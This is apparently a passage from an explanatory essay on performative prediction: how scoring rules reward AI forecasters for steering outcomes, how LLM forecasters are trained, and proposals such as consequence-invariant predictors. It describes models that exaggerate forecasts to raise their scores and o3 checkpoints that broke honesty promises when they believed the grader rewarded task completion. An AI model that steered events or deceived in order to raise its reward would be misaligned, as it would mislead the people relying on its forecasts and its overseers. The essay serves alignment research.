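The model scores best by publishing a forecast of 80%, which is 12 points too high. Exaggerating raises its score because it pushes the real chance further from 50%, which makes the result easier to predict. Above 80%, the added error lowers the score more than the added predictability raises it. If every ten points in the forecast added six points to the real chance instead of four, and 60% were still the only accurate forecast, the model would score best by forecasting a 100% chance of success.

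The convex form of a proper score shows how large the error will be. Let G be the curve of honest expected payment and f(p) the real chance after the model publishes p. The expected score is the height at f(p) of the line that touches G at p, which is G(p) + G′(p)(f(p) − p). At the best forecast, a small change in p must make no difference. Setting the rate of change to zero gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) · G′(p)/G″(p)

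The error therefore equals the strength of the forecast's influence on the event times the slope of the payment curve, divided by the curve's curvature. It is zero only if a small change in the forecast does not affect the event or the payment curve is level at that point. The quadratic score's curve is level only at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the influence is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, the best-paying forecast is accurate with probability zero. This result excludes forecasts that rule out some outcome.

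For the quadratic score, the ratio G′/G″ is the distance of the forecast from 50%. In the example, that distance is 30 points, and 0.4 × 30 gives the error of 12. With more than two outcomes, the same product is an upper limit on the error, measured as the distance between the two lists of probabilities. In simulations with five outcomes, this limit exceeded the actual error by only 0.06 on average. A practical drawback is that the principal can calculate the limit only after seeing the forecast.

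A score designer can shrink the error by choosing a curve that bends sharply relative to its slope. The specially designed score for yes-or-no events described earlier uses an exponential curve, which makes its penalties very uneven. To keep the error on the crowdfunding site below one point, a score with an exponential curve must penalize a small mistake near 67% about 800 times as heavily as the same mistake near 50%. A model trained with such a score might learn little about forecasting events with probabilities near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error as small as the principal likes if she knows only a limit on the forecast's influence.

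The developer can also change how the model learns from its score. Suppose the site publishes 80% for many similar campaigns and 68% of them succeed. The developer then trains the model to predict those results as if its forecasts had not affected them, so the model is not rewarded for changing them. The next forecast is 68%, followed by about 63%, then 61%, and so on towards 60%. If the developer instead has the model try various forecasts and reinforces whichever scores best, the model is rewarded for its influence on the results and moves towards 80%. Hudson deliberately included this kind of reward in the training experiments with manipulative models.

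Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated retraining, like some other forms of learning that treat past results as fixed, leads to accurate forecasts under suitable conditions. Retraining removes the reward for steering, but the forecasts still influence events. In the earlier example of the bank run, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if made. A model that starts by forecasting 50% moves down to 10% with retraining, while one that starts at 70% moves up to 90%. Both end up accurate, but the probability of a run depends on the model's starting forecast.

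### When the influence runs only through a decision

If a forecast affects the outcome only through someone's choice, the principal can do better by asking what would happen under each choice. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, by Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, illustrates this with a forecast of Covid-19 cases. Suppose the authorities impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many cases exceeds 50%, and distancing always works. A forecast above 50% prevents the outbreak and one below 50% allows it, so no forecast can come true. But a forecaster can predict many cases without distancing and few with it, which is correct whatever the authorities decide.

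Boeken and colleagues represent the situation as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Arrows run from the forecast to the action and from the action to the outcome. Another may run straight from the forecast to the outcome, for example if a frightening forecast keeps people at home without any order. Their first theorem is that a principal who knows only which arrows exist can be sure that an accurate forecast exists if and only if the diagram leaves no other connection between forecast and outcome once the action is given. If people also stay at home voluntarily, she can restore this condition by asking what would happen under each combination of official orders and voluntary behavior.

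Even when an accurate forecast exists, another forecast may pay the expert more. Under the best-action rule, an ordinary strictly proper score at least gives the expert a reason to be accurate about the action the principal takes. Boeken and colleagues prove that this incentive fails if the forecast can affect her choice in some other way.

Their poster has an example with two actions, X and Y, which succeed 25% and 80% of the time. The principal takes X if the forecast for X is below 50% or the forecast for Y is above 77.5%. Otherwise she takes Y. The forecaster's penalty is the squared gap between his forecast for the chosen action and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If he is honest, she takes X, and his expected penalty is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.188. If he reports 50% for X and 77.5% for Y, she takes Y, and his expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.2 plus 0.025², or about 0.161.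 He therefore misstates the chances of both actions, including the one she takes.

The general proof works the same way. Take a hard-to-predict action and an easy one, and suppose the principal takes the easy one only if its forecast contains one particular small error. A forecaster can then avoid being scored on the hard action by making that error deliberately. No sensible principal would deliberately adopt such a rule, but a developer who doesn't know how users respond to forecasts can't rule it out. The theorem also covers principals who choose partly at random, unless they adjust the payment for the probability of choosing each action, as in the scheme of Chen and colleagues.

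Boeken and colleagues offer two solutions. The first applies when the principal follows the best-action rule and the score's designer knows her utility function. As in the earlier case of a principal who knows that her options differ by at least 10, the forecaster receives her utility plus a strictly proper score, weighted so lightly that the forecaster can't gain by causing a worse action. If utilities and scores both lie between 0 and 1, the score's weight must be smaller than the gap in expected utility between any two actions. Boeken and colleagues think such a gap is plausible for bold choices, such as a risky operation.

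The second solution removes the stake by charging the forecaster only for his error, as in the earlier example of a company with two sites. Suppose the principal tries the chosen action n times and a share s of the attempts succeed. The charge for a forecast p is

(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

The first part is the squared gap between the forecast and the observed success rate. The second is an estimate of how much of that squared gap comes from luck. As with two sites, the average charge is the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance.

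This method doesn't require the designer to know the principal's utility or how she decides. It also works when forecasts influence outcomes directly, as long as some forecast would come true. On the crowdfunding site, a forecast of 80% would receive an average penalty of 0.0144, and a forecast of 60% would receive none. But the designer needs at least two results under the same forecast and action, which is easy for a site with thousands of similar campaigns and impossible for a single merger. The penalty is also zero for every self-fulfilling forecast, so it doesn't train the newspaper's model to forecast a 10% chance of a bank run rather than a 90% chance.

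Boeken and colleagues also show that if the principal always gives every action some chance of being chosen, a developer who fits conditional forecasts to data from past decisions gets accurate forecasts after one round of retraining. On the crowdfunding site, by contrast, each round only brought the forecast closer to 60%. They concede that the assumption that forecasts affect outcomes only through the listed actions may be hard to justify in practice.

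### Language models that learn from accuracy scores

Researchers now train language models to forecast by rewarding them with scores that statisticians designed for people. The most common choice is the negative Brier score, a version of the quadratic score that subtracts the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used it to train a model with 14 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions. When the model failed to give a readable probability, one version of the reward applied the maximum penalty of 1, and another applied 0.25, the penalty a forecast of 50% receives whatever the outcome. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model trained with such scores matched the accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated,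 meaning that its probabilities agreed more closely with how often the events happened.

In theory, every strictly proper score rewards the same honest forecasts. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested whether the choice of score matters in practice. It trained the open model GPT-OSS-120b on questions about past news events with five different proper scores, keeping everything else the same, including the data and the number of training steps. Most versions improved on the untrained model. The version trained on the Brier score did best on that score and was best at telling events that happened from events that didn't, while the version trained on the logarithmic score was the best calibrated. The models evidently did not maximize their scores perfectly, since perfect maximizers would all have given the same forecasts.

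A reward that only counts right answers isn't proper. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that a model trained with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise will become overconfident. Like a lump sum paid to an expert for success, this reward encourages the model to choose the best answer but not to state its chance of being right.

When a model must give an answer as well as state its confidence, the problem from 2010 recurs. The model's answer corresponds to the principal's action, because the developer scores only the answer the model gave. Suppose the reward is the negative Brier score alone, and an answer has chance p of being correct. The honest expected penalty is p(1 − p), which is zero for an answer that can't be right, so the model could avoid any penalty by answering "Unknown" to every question with zero confidence. If the developer adds 1 for a correct answer, the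 honest expected reward becomes p − p(1 − p) = p², the payment curve that Othman and Sandholm proposed. This reward rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer it considers most likely and stating its confidence honestly.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) compared these two kinds of reward on open-ended forecasting questions. Rewarding accuracy plus the Brier score produced more correct answers than rewarding the Brier score alone, with an equally good Brier score on validation questions. The model answered "Unknown" in only about 4% of samples and made low-confidence guesses on other hard questions. The paper suggests a different reason for the result, that a model with low confidence gains little from being right and so stops exploring. Either way, the combined reward gives the model an incentive to choose a correct answer, but the model can't gain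 by changing the event.

Newer systems forecast the same event repeatedly as news arrives. *AlphaBet* (2026) sums a model's scores across several dates and proves that, under its assumptions, the total is highest when the model honestly reports what the evidence on each date supports. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) replays past events so that models can practise searching and forecasting as if the outcome were still unknown. Its test uses 230 held-out events, and the model sees neither the outcomes nor betting-market prices.

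All these forecasting models learn from questions whose outcomes their answers can't affect, so the theorems about decisions give no reason to expect their training to reward steering. That could change as developers start to learn from forecasts in use. *Narrow Decision Models* recommends reinforcement learning for cases where the developer observes only the result of the action taken. Its example is a system that sends each message to one of several departments and learns only whether that department was the right one. Xu et al. note that nobody has yet tested whether a model trained on news questions does equally well when trading with real money.

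*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) shows how a forecaster can gain accuracy by influencing the people it forecasts. In the experiment, 201 participants repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two while an AI predicted their choices. The researchers had fixed the predictions in advance, so the AI wasn't learning. When it always predicted two boxes, its accuracy rose as people adapted their behavior, while always predicting one box left its accuracy about the same. A developer who rewarded accuracy in this setting would have favored the AI that always predicted two boxes.

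### Does a trained model pursue its reward?

Rewarding a model for steering doesn't by itself give it the goal of steering. The main objection to applying the theorems to AI comes from Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In the theorems, the expert knows the payment rule and chooses the report that pays best. In reinforcement learning, the reward is a signal that changes the model, and Turner argues that the model need not pursue reward or even have a concept of it.

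Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to bin the trash, such as a habit of picking up objects that look like trash. The robot may later discover that the button changes its behavior, but nothing in its training has given it a reason to press the button itself. Turner compares this to evolution, which selected people for having many surviving descendants without making that their main goal. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the only rewarded goal is a red object, training doesn't favor a model that seeks reward over one that seeks red objects.

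In a comment on the essay, Paul Christiano wrote that a model with a sophisticated understanding of the world can get more reward by choosing whatever it predicts will produce reward than by trying to complete the task. Training should therefore favor such models over time. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, suggested that much depends on how often the reward differs from the task. A model might learn to pursue the task if the two almost always agree, but if small differences are everywhere, a model that pursues the reward itself will keep doing slightly better.

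When a model forecasts events it can't affect, honest forecasts get the highest expected score under a strictly proper scoring rule, so training doesn't favor a model that tries to maximize its score over one that reports its best estimate. But when people act on the forecasts, the honest forecast almost never has the highest expected score, which gives the model that tries to maximize its score a regular advantage.

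Training can also produce steering in a model that has no concept of its score. On the crowdfunding site, a forecast of 61% earns about 0.0016 more on average than the accurate 60%. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned more, so the model's forecasts gradually rise. Wang and Pfeiffer found that most of their simple learning programs missed a lie that would have earned them more, because a small lie didn't change the principal's choice and so earned nothing extra. Here even the smallest exaggeration raises the average score slightly, so a program that improves by small steps can reach 80%. It would need a lot of practice, however, because scores vary so much by chance between campaigns that a difference of 0.0016 shows up clearly only over tens of thousands of forecasts.

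Turner's objection still limits what we can conclude from this. A model that has learned to exaggerate on a crowdfunding site has a habit suited to crowdfunding, and it need not look for other ways to raise its score, such as tampering with the record of which campaigns succeeded. Only a model that had learned to pursue the score in general would have a reason to do that.

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can push models in that direction. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents stating that the system grading the model rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that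 reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's behavior depended far more on what it believed the grader would reward. This is hard to explain if the model had only learned habits that suited its tasks. But the experiment doesn't show whether the model valued reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in some kinds of situations but not others, and they tested coding and honesty rather than forecasting.

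A developer can't settle the question by looking at behavior during training. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, rival theories of what models will want share the justification that a model with any of these motives would behave in ways that reinforcement learning rewards. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that models can behave almost identically in training but very differently in use.

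Suppose two models have learned only from past events. One reports its best estimate, and the other reports whatever it expects to score best. Under a strictly proper score, they give the same answer to every training question. If the crowdfunding site then publishes their forecasts and the second model expects to be graded, the first forecasts 60% and the second forecasts 80%. Training on past events therefore removes the reward for steering but doesn't guarantee a neutral reporter. Hubinger and colleagues similarly warn that if people know only that a model learned to predict, it could do anything in unfamiliar situations. Their proposals assume a model that makes each prediction as accurate as it can and doesn't, for example, shape early predictions to make later ones easier.

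### Predictors designed to have no stake

Yoshua Bengio and others have proposed Scientist AI, a system that would estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. The first long description, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), concedes that forecasts can change events. When several forecasts would each come true if made, even a system that only predicts would in effect choose among them.

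*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training rule called consequence-invariance. The developer may train the predictor only on a fixed set of data and may never reward or select it for what happens after people use its predictions. This also forbids keeping whichever version of the model proved most accurate in use. The developer may record later events and add them to the data for a new model, but only as ordinary observations.

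The rule also applies to choosing between trained models. Suppose a company builds ten forecasting models by this method, sells them for a year, and keeps the one whose forecasts were most accurate for its clients. The company has then selected for accuracy after people acted on the forecasts, even though no single model received a reward. A model that happened to steer its clients towards predictable results would have had an advantage.

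Bengio and colleagues also consider whether training might produce a dangerous predictor by accident. They prove that the probability of this is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors among all those that fit the training data about equally well, times the most that training could multiply this share. If the share were one in a billion and training could multiply it by a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. They argue that the share is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that training wouldn't multiply it much because nothing rewards the consequences of those errors. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that other people build on top of the predictor.

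In this design, the predictor only estimates what would happen after each possible announcement. When several forecasts would come true if announced, separate software picks one by rules that people have written and checked. For the newspaper's bank forecast, the rule might be to publish the self-fulfilling forecast with the lowest chance of a run. The published forecast still influences what happens, but people have chosen the direction of that influence and can inspect the rule.

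*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) proposes to remove this choice as well by having the system answer with a range that a rule fixes in advance. Suppose the crowdfunding campaign would have a 50% chance of success if the site published nothing. A forecast of 50% would raise the chance to 56%, a forecast of 56% would raise it to 58.4%, and so on towards 60%. In a simple case like this, Heitzig's rule gives the range from 50% to 60%.

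Other researchers have suggested asking what would happen if nobody read the answer, but Heitzig objects that this describes the wrong world, because the person asking will read it. Giving a range has drawbacks too. Heitzig notes that it is hard to reward honest ranges with a proper scoring rule, and a range can also be too wide to help. In one of Heitzig's examples, a founder asks about her startup's chance of success, and forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each prove accurate if she were told it. A range that includes every self-fulfilling forecast would have to cover at least 10% to 90%.
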